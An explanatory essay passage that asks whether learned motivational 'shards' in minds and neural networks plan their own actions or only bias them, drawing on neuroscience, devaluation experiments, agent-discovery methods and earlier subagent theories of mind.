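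The commenter still expected planning circuits to emerge in a large enough network without a designer or evolution installing them. The objection was that "shard" may not name anything new. A reader of Pope and Turner's essay had the same worry and compared their model to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo has a network that evaluates positions, and that network surely treats different kinds of position differently, but it's unclear whether calling its parts shards helps. If it doesn't, the juice-shard has no plans of its own, and the question about planning applies instead to whatever uses the value function.

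### Byrnes's thought generator

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, has described a design with a single planner in much more detail. He published it in 2022 and was still revising it in June 2026. He stresses that it is his own view and that neuroscientists have no consensus on these matters.

The design has three main parts. A *thought generator*, roughly the cortex, produces one thought at a time, which might be a plan, a memory or a tune. *Thought assessors*, perhaps hundreds or thousands of small learned circuits, then each predict one innate signal based on that thought. If the thought is "I'm going to eat candy", one assessor predicts a sweet taste, while others might predict tears or goosebumps. These predictions form a scorecard, which goes to a mostly hardwired *steering subsystem* in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem combines the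 scorecard with direct information about things like pain and hunger to produce an overall rating. If the rating is good, the thought gets stronger, calls up further thoughts and can start moving the muscles. If it is bad, the brain drops the thought and the generator produces another.

The steering subsystem can also override what the assessors have learned. An animal may have learned that a very salty taste is bad, but if its body is short of salt, the steering subsystem immediately treats a prediction of salt as good.

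In Byrnes's design, a single component makes all the proposals and the assessors only grade them. The assessors aren't quite shards, because an assessor predicts an innate signal such as sweetness, whereas the juice-shard bids for juice. The juice-shard would presumably be distributed across the learned links between the world model's concept of juice and the assessors that respond to it.

Byrnes also argues that several planners can't work at once. A thought like "I'll go to the gym" is a pattern across practically the whole cortex, and "I'll go to the café" uses many of the same neurons, so a person can't think both at the same time. They have to think of the gym, then of the café, and keep whichever seems better. He imagines an ancient fish doing the same at a fork in a kelp forest, and cites recordings from rats whose brains represented the two arms of a maze one after the other. If he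 is right, this counts strongly against full subagents, which need their own workspaces. A juice-subagent couldn't work on a plan while the child was thinking about blocks. Byrnes allows that weak activity in small patches of cortex may grow into the next thought, but he doubts that it develops far before one pattern has to take over.

Some choices work more like an auction. In lampreys, which are jawless fish, separate brain regions handle tracking prey, fleeing and clinging to rocks. Each region constantly signals the striatum for control of the muscles. The striatum blocks them by default and gives control to the region with the strongest signal. A reader of Pope and Turner's essay noticed how much this resembles bidding shards, and Byrnes accepts it as one part of how a thought forms. But the lamprey's regions compete over actions, which requires no plan, so the resemblance is better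 evidence for bidding than for planning.

One of Byrnes's readers wondered why a brain would have separate parts for proposing and grading, when the generator already learns from feedback. Byrnes answered that estimating how good a course of action is and finding courses of action with good estimates are different jobs. If the same learning rule could adjust both, it would quickly end up changing the grading, because that is the easiest way to get a good grade. That is a problem for any shard that both searches for plans and scores them, unless something outside the shard keeps its scores accurate.

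A hunger striker is harder to explain with a single planner. Byrnes argues that the wish for freedom and the wish for food both come from innate drives, yet only the wish for freedom gets clever support, such as commitments that make it difficult to give in. Pope described the same asymmetry with the hidden Oreos, and it can make one motive seem to plan while the other seems like a reflex. Byrnes explains it without giving either motive its own planner. Making such a commitment requires thinking about oneself, and people strongly associate thoughts about themselves with how they would look to others. Those thoughts bring in pride and other social instincts, which favor the strike, so the single planner produces better plans for continuing it than for ending it.

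### Searching now or using a cached answer

Whether a shard plans also depends on when the work happens. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge, who also wrote the machine-learning reading of shards as cached behaviors, develops its distinction between direct methods, which search on the spot, and amortized ones, which rely on earlier training. For an agent choosing a plan *p* in situation *s*, we can write the difference as

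$$\text{direct: } \; p = \arg\max_{p'} \, U(s, p') \qquad\qquad \text{amortized: } \; p = f_\theta(s)$$

where $U(s, p')$ scores the predicted result of a candidate plan, and training has already fitted the weights $\theta$ of the network $f$ on many earlier situations. On the left, the agent compares plans now. On the right, it computes one answer and acts on it.

A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, whereas one that relies on amortization must be trained on millions of games. Once trained, the amortized program takes much less computation to run, but in unfamiliar positions it can only generalize from its training. The searching program can find a move unlike any it has played before.

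Millidge thinks shard theory mainly describes amortized agents. But the most capable systems often combine amortization with search. AlphaGo uses one learned network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate how good a position is, so its search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game. Pope and Turner's greedy search also combines them. Shards supply cached judgments of unfinished plans, and the planner does a little searching with them. Shard theorists generally don't deny that agents search. When a commenter argued that planning over a world model is unavoidable where there is no behavior to copy and too little room for trial and error, the reply was that shard theory wasn't an argument against such planning.

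A shard that appears to plan could therefore be doing at least three things. It could be running its own search. It could be starting a search in a planner it shares with other shards, which requires only a cached habit. Or it could be producing cached answers first found by an earlier search or by luck. These are very hard to tell apart in familiar situations, so it makes sense to look for differences in unfamiliar ones. A commenter under *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* suggested that shards sometimes bid directly for an output, such as licking a lollipop in view, and sometimes bid for control of a local optimization module, which then picks the output that the competing shards score highest. Such a module would be a shared planner, even if it only worked on small problems.

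Millidge concludes from psychological research that people use both kinds of optimization. They act almost entirely from cached responses when a task is familiar, when they aren't concentrating or when they are juggling several tasks. They can plan when a task is new and difficult and they have energy to spare. So the same person's juice-shard might look like a planner in the morning and a reflex at the end of a long day. If distraction weakens foresight about food, money and friends all at once, a single shared planner explains this more easily than a separate planner in each shard, although separate planners could also depend on the same limited attention.

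Amortized training might also produce a direct optimizer inside the network, because for some problems the best learned mapping carries out a search. Millidge thought in 2022 that this would be difficult within a single pass through a network, which has a fixed number of steps and no loops, but more feasible across several passes, for example when a language model writes intermediate results to a scratchpad and reads them back. One commenter thought even this was too confident, since nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires and the range of possible networks is enormous. Researchers can check whether real networks contain planners by looking inside them.

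### Planning as a social habit

An essay written in January 2023 and published three years later rejects the whole progression from reflexes to heuristics to a general planner. It argues that what we call long-term planning is a collection of separate habits that people pick up from one another.

The essay mainly disputes an example from Byrnes, in which someone plans ahead and orders a princess cake. Byrnes explains this as planning with a world model. The essay's author thinks it more likely that Byrnes learned socially to associate thinking about food with ordering it far in advance. The author likes cake too, but had never thought of ordering food a week early. The cake also arrives a week after the order, which is a very long gap for credit assignment to bridge. Similarly, most students who look at colleges near the end of high school do so because it is the normal thing to do. The author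 suggests that human behavior looks goal-directed because cultures have spent thousands of years copying the habits of successful people.

The essay is based largely on introspection, and its author admits to knowing little about the relevant fields. The credit-assignment argument is also weaker than it looks, because someone can simply tell a child that ordered cakes arrive, and a world model can store that fact without any reward. The author accepts that people hold such beliefs but doesn't want to count them as planning through a world model, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

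The chair and the shelf aren't a counterexample, since the author grants that people have very general heuristics for their immediate surroundings. A better test would be someone making a long-term plan that nobody had taught them, as inventors and generals sometimes seem to do. The author would probably answer that these people had learned habits such as listing their options, doubting their first idea and imagining how each option might fail. But a person who has learned these habits and can apply them to a new problem has learned to plan. The juice-shard and every other shard could then use this way of planning, even though the child learned it from other people and not from juice.

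## What would tell a planning shard from an action bias?

To tell the two apart, we can hold the situation fixed and change only what the agent expects an action to lead to. A goal-directed part of the agent will then push for the action more or less strongly than before, while an action bias will push just as hard. If $b(a \mid c, o)$ is a shard's push for action *a* in context *c* when the agent predicts outcome *o*, then for an action bias

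$$b(a \mid c, o) = b(a \mid c, o') \quad \text{for all outcomes } o, o'$$

A goal-directed shard bids differently for at least some pair of predicted outcomes, even when what it sees is the same. Suppose a child has just watched a sibling drink the last of the juice and put the pouch back on the table, where it looks the same as before. A reaching reflex would still fire at full strength, whereas a shard that bids for predicted juice would not bid to reach for the pouch, because it predicts no juice.

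The comparison has to come before the child tries the empty pouch, because a few disappointments would weaken the reflex too. A shard that only bids on a shared planner's predictions would also pass this test, so passing doesn't show that a shard is a subagent.

### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists developed a test of this kind for animals in the 1980s, called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then put the rat off the food, most often by pairing it with an injection that causes illness. Under the standard interpretation, given in *Place vs. Response Learning*, a rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit, and a rat that stops was pressing to get the food. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, add that a goal-directed action must also respond to changes in whether it still causes the outcome.

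In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) tested mice in both ways. The mice learned to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, then practiced on the final reward schedule for either two days or seven. For the devaluation test, the researchers let each mouse drink as much as it liked of one flavor for 45 minutes, then gave it the lever for ten minutes with no rewards, so it couldn't learn anything new from the results. Mice with two days of practice pressed less after filling up on the flavor they used to work for than after filling up on the other one. For mice with seven days of practice, the flavor made no difference. In the other test, a drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds, and each press restarted the wait. The mice with seven days of practice pressed more and so got fewer drinks.

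Failing such a test is weaker evidence than passing it. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may keep pressing a lever because it is confused, has forgotten something, or can't combine what it knows about the lever with what it now wants. In each case, the cause would be a goal-directed process working badly rather than a habit.

The devaluation can also fail. In some experiments, people pressed keys for snacks, ate one of the snacks until they were full, and often went on pressing for it. Some researchers took this as a sign that habits can form after a single day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money, so that the devalued outcome cost participants something. Most of the 107 participants in the main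 analysis adjusted their responses, however long they had trained. Habit-like pressing was more common among participants for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including people who had misunderstood the instructions.

When researchers test a neural network, they need to check that the change has reached its world model. If the network still represents the pouch as full, a goal-directed juice-shard would bid for it as strongly as a reflex would. The time allowed for a response also matters. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people acted from habit when they had to respond very quickly but were goal-directed when they had longer to prepare.

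A single decision can contain both kinds of influence. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that learned two actions for two different foods, always in alternation, so that the second action came after the first food. The experimenters stopped rewarding both actions until the rats gave up, then gave them the first food for free. The rats performed the second action rather than the one that had earned this food, even when the experimenters had devalued the food, because it was working as a cue. But in a similar experiment, devaluing the food that an action *earned* made the rats perform that action less vigorously. Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that a cue selects an action much as a reflex would, and that the expected result then determines whether the animal carries it out. If shards work like this, a test of the whole agent's behavior would show only the combined effect.

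### A stored map can pass half the test

An agent can respond to a changed reward without being able to plan. A successor representation is a learned record of which situations tend to follow which. The agent combines it with a separate estimate of how rewarding each situation is:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\, R(s')$$

Here $M(s, s')$ is how much the agent expects to be in situation *s′* after *s*, with later visits counting for less, and $R(s')$ is the reward there. Suppose the child's record gives 0.5 for getting juice once the chair is under the shelf, and juice is worth 10 points. Having the chair there is then worth 5 points, the same as the juice-shard's bid for it in the earlier example. If the child learns that the juice has gone sour and is now worth −10, the value drops to −5 at once. But if a parent moves the juice to the fridge, the record still gives 0.5, and the value stays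 at 5 until the child climbs up and finds nothing.

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains that a change in reward spreads immediately through a well-learned sequence, while a change in the sequence itself does not. Artificial agents that use a version of this method have the same limitation. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), what they learn is tied to the dynamics of the environment where they learned it.

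*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that can distinguish planning from reliance on a successor representation in people. Participants see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped, and finally choose between the two opening pictures. Someone who plans should reverse their preference after either swap, whereas someone relying on a successor representation should reverse it only when the rewards are swapped. A shard that plans would likewise have to respond both when its goal loses value and when the route to that goal changes.

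### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, but it is not an agent in this sense because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, since it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

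Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. These numbers swap if someone changes the cheese probability from 0.9 to 0.1, or if the ice makes the mouse slide the wrong way with probability 0.75. A mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will then choose left.

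To test whether the mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese, we could make its chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. The mouse should then stop adapting to the ice. If it still went left or right depending on how slippery the floor was, something other than cheese would have to be influencing its choice.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the new heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning similarly. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally won't adapt once training has stopped.

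By the same reasoning, the baby's reaching reflex and the reward system that strengthens it together form an agent, even if the reflex alone is as rigid as a thermostat. To learn about the shard itself, we have to prevent further learning during the test, as withholding the rewards did for the mice. A network with frozen weights could still pass if it can use new information about the world to work out a different action.

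### A useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the consequences of an action for OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved one step at a time through a small text maze. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were toward the key. In another set of mazes, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key 67% of the time.

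The model mostly ignored the useless key when fetching it meant a detour, so its behavior was largely sensitive to consequences. The remaining pull toward the key looks like an action bias, but it adapts to where the key is, which might mean going left in one maze and up in another. It doesn't adapt to whether the key is useful. We could call it a reflex for approaching keys or a minor goal of having them. The model may also have sometimes assumed that a key must be there for a reason, which would be a mistaken belief rather than a bias. Arghal and colleagues also decoded rough maps and plans from the model's internal activity, and such measurements could in principle help distinguish a mistaken belief from a bias.

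A mouse that runs to some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so we can't tell from the mouse's behavior whether it wants some. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue from puzzles like these, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behavior or from a system's internal states.

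This is a good objection to giving a system a single score for how goal-directed it is. It is weaker against a comparison between two specific hypotheses. The juice-shard might pursue juice, sugar or something cold, but an action bias for reaching should be the same whether or not reaching leads to any of these. The objection does mean that we can call a shard insensitive only to the consequences we have tried changing.

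### The sweets aisle

People who avoid temptation seem to look further ahead than any of these tests require. In an example with invented numbers, a shopper at the door of a supermarket can cut through the sweets aisle, which saves time and is worth +1, or go around it, which is worth 0. Buying sweets is worth +10 to a sweet-shard and −10 to a health-shard, and each shard's bid is this value multiplied by the shard's activation. The sweet-shard's activation is 0.2 at the door and 1.0 in the aisle, where the sweets are in view. The health-shard's is always 0.6.

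Suppose both shards are action biases. At the door, nothing opposes the small push toward the shortcut, so the shopper cuts through. In the aisle, the sweet-shard pushes for buying with 10 points and the health-shard pushes against it with 6, which leaves +4, so the shopper buys the sweets.

Now suppose that a planner compares whole plans at the door, and the shards score them by how active they are at that moment:

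| Plan | Time saved | Sweet-shard (0.2) | Health-shard (0.6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut through, buy nothing | +1 | 0 | 0 | **+1** |
| Cut through, buy sweets | +1 | +2 | −6 | −3 |

The best plan is to cut through the aisle and buy nothing. But once the shopper is there, the sweet-shard is fully active and buying scores +4 again, so the plan fails. The shopper ends up with the sweets in both cases, even though in the second case every shard responded to predicted consequences and the shopper had a plan.

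In a third version, the planner also predicts how active the shards will be later. It predicts that the shopper will buy sweets once in the aisle, so it rules out "cut through, buy nothing". Cutting through therefore scores 1 + 2 − 6 = −3, and the shopper goes round.

Economists would call the shopper in the second version a naive chooser, who makes plans without allowing for a later change in preferences. The shopper in the third version is a sophisticated chooser, who foresees the change and picks the best plan among those their later self will carry out. In economic models, preferences usually change because a reward is getting closer in time, but here they change because the shopper sees the sweets.

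The third shopper uses the later activations only to predict what will happen, and still judges the result by the activations at the door. If it also judged the plan by the later activations, cutting through and buying would score 1 + 10 − 6 = +5, and it would go straight in. Avoidance therefore depends on which moment's values the planner uses, as well as on foresight.

### Who did the planning?

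Pope and Turner attribute this kind of temptation avoidance to shards that can plan. But as with the hidden Oreos, a shared planner could have made the prediction. The health-shard in the table only bids −6 against a predicted purchase, as it would in the aisle. The total is −3 whether the shard or a shared planner did the planning, so the shopper's route shows that something plans over future contexts but doesn't show which of the two it is.

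It might not even show that much if the shopper has learned to walk round this one aisle. To check, we could tell the shopper that the store has moved the sweets from aisle 3 to aisle 5. A habit would still steer the shopper away from aisle 3, while a planner would steer them away from aisle 5. To locate the planner, we would have to intervene on the shards themselves, for instance by editing signals inside a network, as Turner's team did with a maze-solving network.

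One option is to disable the health-shard. The shopper would then cut through and buy sweets, whether that shard had done its own planning or relied on a shared planner. But suppose a friend bets the shopper 5 points' worth of money that they will come out with sweets. In the aisle, the sweet-shard's 10 points would still win, so the shopper can only collect by staying out. A shared planner would foresee this and send the shopper round to win the money. If only the health-shard could foresee temptation, the shopper would walk in, confident of winning, and lose the bet. Seeing the shopper go round would tell us less, because a money-shard with its own planner would lead to the same choice.

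Manusky and colleagues did something comparable in well-practiced mice. When they inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the mice became sensitive to both tests again. The ability to act for a goal had evidently survived the practice. Balleine and Dezfouli caution that habits are fast, so removing one may simply give a slower process time to act. Disabling one part can therefore show what the other parts can do without showing how they normally interact.

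Another test is to give one shard false information. Suppose researchers could alter only the signals that reach the health-shard, so that it treated the sweets as being in aisle 5 when they were in aisle 3. If the shard only bids, it would object to the wrong plans when the planner proposed them, but if it does its own planning, it would come up with new routes around aisle 5. This test might be impossible if all the shards share one world model, as Turner guesses, because the false information would then mislead every shard at once.

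The most informative test may be to change what a shard's bids achieve. Suppose that the planner starts to count the health-shard's bids at half their value. A shard that only scores predicted outcomes would still bid −6 against buying sweets, which the planner would now count as −3. A subagent that wanted fewer sweets, and could tell what had happened, would bid −12 to make up for it. It would probably have been exaggerating from the start, since in the aisle a bid of −6 loses to the sweet-shard's 10 points and a bid of −11 would win. This applies Kenton and colleagues' definition to the bids themselves. A bidder's output depends on what *plans* lead to, while a subagent's also depends on what its *bids* lead to. (Researchers would again have to stop further learning, because reward could gradually strengthen a bid without any strategy behind it.)

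A part that passes may still have a different goal from the one we expect. Kenton and colleagues analyze a common design for reinforcement learners in which an actor chooses actions using a critic's estimates of the reward for each one. They model the actor as maximizing the critic's estimate *Y* and the critic as maximizing $-(R - Y)^2$, where *R* is the actual reward. The critic responds to changes in what actions lead to, but its goal is accuracy, so it does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one. A juice-shard trained to predict juice could similarly pass as an agent without favoring juice.

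The number of agents also depends on how much detail the model includes. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in the detailed description of this design and one agent in a simpler one, and they consider both descriptions accurate. Their method also merges agents that share an objective. If the shopper had a vanity-shard with exactly the same aim as the health-shard, the method would count the two as one agent, even if each did its own planning.

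### Are there separate shards to test?

Chan, who wrote the nine-thesis summary, accepts that an agent's policy consists of fragments but doubts that this tells us much. We can divide almost any policy, even a perfectly rational agent's, into pieces that apply in different contexts. The more distinctive claim is that different shards care about different things, such as juice or candy, and Chan says this doesn't match their own experience.

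Suppose the shopper in the supermarket example has one fixed set of values, with saving time worth +1 and buying sweets worth −4 wherever they are. We can divide their policy into two fragments, "at the door, cut through" and "in the aisle, walk past the sweets", but the fragments never conflict. As Pope remarked about the Oreos, someone with fixed values gains nothing by staying away. A shopper who gives up time to avoid the aisle is better evidence for conflicting values. This isn't conclusive, since resisting sweets might just be unpleasant, so we should also check whether the shopper buys them when taken into the aisle.

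The theory's definition also excludes arbitrary fragments of a policy, since the computations in a shard must come from similar past reinforcement events. If sweets stopped being rewarding for a while, the parts of the policy reinforced by sweets should weaken together and leave the rest mostly unchanged. Fragments an observer chose for convenience would have no particular reason to change this way.

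If the "one-big-circuit" view that Millidge discusses is right, there are no separable shards to test. Image-recognition networks seemed to support this view, but by 2022 researchers had isolated circuits in language models for specific jobs, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. Millidge warned that researchers understood language models much less well than image networks. Millidge also knew of almost no studies of the insides of reasonably large policy-gradient networks, the most relevant kind for shard theory.

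Tangling would not affect the devaluation test, because we can change an outcome without knowing anything about the network's internals. It would affect any test that disables a single shard or feeds false information to it. Tangling is probably a matter of degree. Suppose switching off the units most involved in buying sweets reduced purchases of sweets by 90%. If purchases of bread fell by 3%, we could reasonably say we had found a sweet-shard, but if they fell by 60%, we would have damaged shopping in general.

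Millidge also describes a network in which shards would not compete over actions. The network would choose an action by comparing the current situation with past ones that led to reward. Different parts of it might interpret the scene differently, with one treating the aisle as a shortcut and another as a place where the shopper buys sweets. An experimenter could not then change what the bids achieve, because the network would settle on one action before any bidding could take place.

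## How do shards compare with the subagents in other theories of mind?

Marvin Minsky, George Ainslie, Kaj Sotala and the therapists behind Internal Family Systems described the mind as a collection of parts before Pope and Turner wrote about shards. The theories differ on whether the parts have goals, make plans, hold their own beliefs and stay active all the time. On most of these points, shards are less unusual than a reader might expect from the phrase "not full subagents".

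### Minsky's agencies and Ainslie's interests

Minsky, a pioneer of AI, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence comes from many small processes that aren't intelligent by themselves. He called these processes agents and groups of them agencies. Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, quotes Minsky's account of getting sleepy over a problem. Minsky imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and an angry wish to frustrate Challenger kept him working. Strangely, Challenger had never been interested in problems of that sort.

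In Minsky's explanation, his agency for Work used Anger to stop Sleep. Work couldn't control either one directly, so it had to use a fantasy to arouse Anger. If Work could turn off Sleep directly, we would wear out our bodies, and if it could turn on Anger directly, we would be fighting all the time. Minsky supposes that evolution removed these direct connections, so agencies have to learn which indirect methods work on one another.

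Work seems to be planning here, since it picks a fantasy for its effect on Anger, but a habit could produce the same fantasy. If thoughts of a rival had once kept Minsky awake, reward could have strengthened the tendency to think of rivals when sleepy, just as it could train a juice-shard to bring up memories of juice. Minsky's theory allows for both planning and habit, because large agencies consist of smaller and simpler ones. The critic who wanted shard theory to explain how simple rules combine into goal-directed units cited Minsky as a precedent.

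Ainslie, a psychiatrist, uses the word "interest" for the mental processes that a particular kind of reward has selected. That is very close to the definition of a shard. The main thing that decides which interest prevails, however, is how soon its reward will arrive. Ainslie argues that people discount a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* roughly as

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where *k* measures how impatient they are. This curve is very steep just before a reward, so a small reward can briefly look better than a larger, later one.

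*Akrasia as a collective action problem* gives an example of akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment), although it doesn't use this formula. Maud sets her alarm for 6 a.m., then hits the snooze button repeatedly, as if BedtimeMaud and MorningMaud were different people. To apply the formula, suppose that sleeping in is worth 5 points at 6 a.m., getting up brings a benefit worth 9 points a day later, and *k* is 1 per day. At 10 p.m., getting up is worth 3.86 and sleeping in 3.75, so she sets the alarm. When it rings, sleeping in is worth 5 and getting up only 4.5, so she hits snooze.

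Ainslie says people escape this through a kind of bargaining between their present and future selves. If Maud expects to do the same thing on the next two mornings as she does today, she has to compare all three mornings at once. Sleeping in is then worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.67 = 9.17 points, and getting up is worth 4.5 + 3 + 2.25 = 9.75, so she gets up. We can call this a deal between interests, but it takes only one process that predicts her later behavior and adds up the values. Shards could make such "deals" without separate planners.

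The parts also don't have to be active at the same time. Sebo (2014) argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* that a person whose beliefs and desires differ between situations can rationally do what seems best for "part of me" while going against what seems best for "me". Maud at 6 a.m. might be such a case, with only one of her "parts" active.

### Protectors and exiles

Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, describes people as having parts called exiles and protectors. Exiles hold memories of painful events. Protectors try to prevent such events from happening again and to keep the exiles' memories out of mind. Sotala's version also includes a default planner, which just looks for the best thing to do. Protectors can override it.

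Sotala gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe, so a protector makes him agree to whatever others ask. As an adult he makes more promises than he can keep, so another protector steers him away from people who might ask for something. He still takes on too much, and eventually a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him a socially acceptable excuse.

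Together, the protectors carry out a strategy that more or less works, but perhaps neither the person nor any part of them ever thought of it. Relief could have reinforced avoiding requests, and sympathy could have reinforced the exhaustion. Sotala compares the result to badly maintained software, where each patch fixes a problem that an earlier patch caused.

Eric may know that his colleagues would accept a "no" and still feel unable to say it. This could be an action bias, or the protector could be goal-directed but have its own outdated belief that refusal leads to punishment. It would be hard to tell which with the tests that separate reflexes from planning shards, because telling Eric new facts about his colleagues might never change what the protector "believes".

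Therapists say they can reach such beliefs by having people recall the original memory and reconsider it. If one session made Eric more relaxed about refusing his boss, his neighbor and his sister, without any practice, an outdated belief would be the better explanation. One of Sotala's readers doubted that a rabbit could reprocess a memory like this and expected its old fears to just fade after repeated false alarms. Another replied that researchers first found in rats that recalling a memory makes it open to change, a process called memory reconsolidation. That makes the therapists' account more plausible, but it doesn't show that the memory belongs to a part.

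### Sotala's bidding subagents

The subagents in Sotala's own theory are the most similar to shards. Sotala defines subagents as independently acting components of a mind, each of which might have its own goals and beliefs, but adds that they can also be more passive. When someone says "part of me wants to go", the part might just be a set of beliefs that a single system uses at one moment and not the next.

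Sotala's subagents send competing bids for or against actions to a selection mechanism. Some of them are goal-directed and others are habitual. Suppose someone reaches for their phone whenever they are bored. Sotala calls the neural pattern behind this habit a subagent, while admitting that this is a drastic simplification. The pattern responds to boredom by producing an intention to look at the phone. If the person learns to notice the intention, a goal-directed subagent can bid for something else, such as smiling and paying attention to pleasant sensations. With repetition, the new response becomes a habit that sends its own bids, and eventually it can win without the goal-directed subagent's help.

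In shard theory's terms, the phone habit is an action bias. Sotala's goal-directed subagents sound more like a juice-shard that responds to predicted juice. If someone imagines exercise making them strong, subagents that care about strength bid for exercise, and their bids are stronger when this result seems more likely. They could do that by responding to a prediction from elsewhere in the brain, without searching for ways to become strong.

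Bids also differ in weight, and protectors' bids carry a lot of it because they concern outcomes that were once catastrophic. Sotala cites a proposal by the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that the brain tracks how uncertain the predictions of its goal-directed and habitual systems are, and gives control to the more reliable one. Long training, predictable tasks and stress all favor habit, so an experienced driver can hold a conversation while steering but has to switch to goal-directed control when someone steps into the road.

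| Part | Has a goal? | Plans? | Own beliefs? | When active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's agency | Larger ones seem to | Possibly, though learned tricks may be enough | Knows something of how other agencies react | When it gains influence over the others |
| Ainslie's interest | Getting a kind of reward | Long-range ones favor commitments made early | Needs none | Strongest when its reward is close |
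| Protector | Preventing an old harm | Unclear | Yes, often outdated | When something resembles the old threat |
| Sotala's subagent | If goal-directed | If goal-directed, perhaps | Often, in a limited sense | Most are usually inactive |
| Shard | Some may | A few may | Turner guesses not | In particular contexts |

### Can a subagent be habitual?

In a summary, Chan had distinguished shards from subagents partly because shards can be dormant and don't plan by default. Sotala replied in January 2023 that most of a person's subagents are probably dormant most of the time too, and that habitual subagents also just carry out strategies learned through reinforcement.

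Sotala added an example of something that looks like a planning subagent but isn't one. Suppose someone's angry subagent often causes harm. Reward then strengthens any mental rule that happens to block the anger, such as one that produces a feeling of confusion instead. The person eventually seems to have a "confusion" subagent that "wants" to keep anger away, but it is only a reinforced rule. Pope's shard against rude thoughts is a similar case.

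Chan agreed that the two theories had a lot in common and said that the summary should have covered Sotala's work. Chan had been thinking of formal models from AI safety, such as John Wentworth's, in which the parts have consistent preferences. Chan found "habitual subagents" a bit weird, since "agent" seems to imply some goal-directedness, and would have put Sotala's theory closer to shard theory than to subagent models. Sotala said that the later posts in the series used "parts" and "subsystems" more for this reason. Sotala might have renamed the whole series if a better term had come to mind, but felt that "subagents", unlike "parts", at least helps counter the idea that the mind is one rational agent.

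Much of this dispute is about the word "subagent". Sotala and Chan both believe that some parts of the mind are habits, that parts can be dormant, and that reinforcement affects which parts prevail. Other authors use "subagent" as loosely as Sotala did. For example, *Selection processes for subagents* applies it both to modules that pursue long-term goals and to modules that act coherently without long-term planning. If a subagent must plan toward its own goal, Sotala's habitual subagents don't qualify, and neither do most shards.

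The word "subagent" may still affect how people treat themselves. In a discussion of akrasia, someone asked a writer whether "conflicting subagents" could replace the writer's phrase "conflicting motor programs". The writer said no, arguing that we don't need to assume agency, only that several programs can be active at once and that consciousness helps manage the conflicts between them. The writer had also seen people who believe in inner agents start to regard parts of themselves as enemies, or try to negotiate with them. If Eric's avoidance is a reflex, negotiating with it is probably a waste of time, and he would do better to practice saying no.

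Chan pointed out that subagent models often include parts with innate desires, whereas shards have to come from reinforcement. Shard theory allows innate reward circuitry and a few innate reactions, but not inborn shards, such as one for obeying authority.

### Do separate memories amount to separate world models?

Sotala's main challenge was to Turner's guess that even advanced shards lack private world models. Sotala asked about therapies that work with parts, because the parts they bring up seem to have world models that are private, or at least not completely shared. Psychologists have also found that people who are upset recall bad things about their lives more easily than people who are happy. Since different moods tend to activate different shards, each shard may usually operate with a different set of memories.

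Sotala then discussed a proposal by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy that people judge an option by retrieving memories that bear on its value. Someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar might recall how each has tasted, how they felt after eating it, whether it is healthy, or their grandmother's apple pie. The memories are in physically separate networks, with only a few "pipes" to the neurons that add up the evidence, so the networks have to take turns. This may be why such decisions take time.

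If this is right, Sotala reasons, each memory network that counts for or against an action is in effect a shard, and also a miniature world model. On this view, shards are "nothing but separate world models". For example, a child's memory that licking juice tasted sweet is a small model of what happens when the child licks juice. The memories of adults teaching the child to say "thank you" are stored elsewhere and contain a model of when people expect thanks, but nothing about licking juice.

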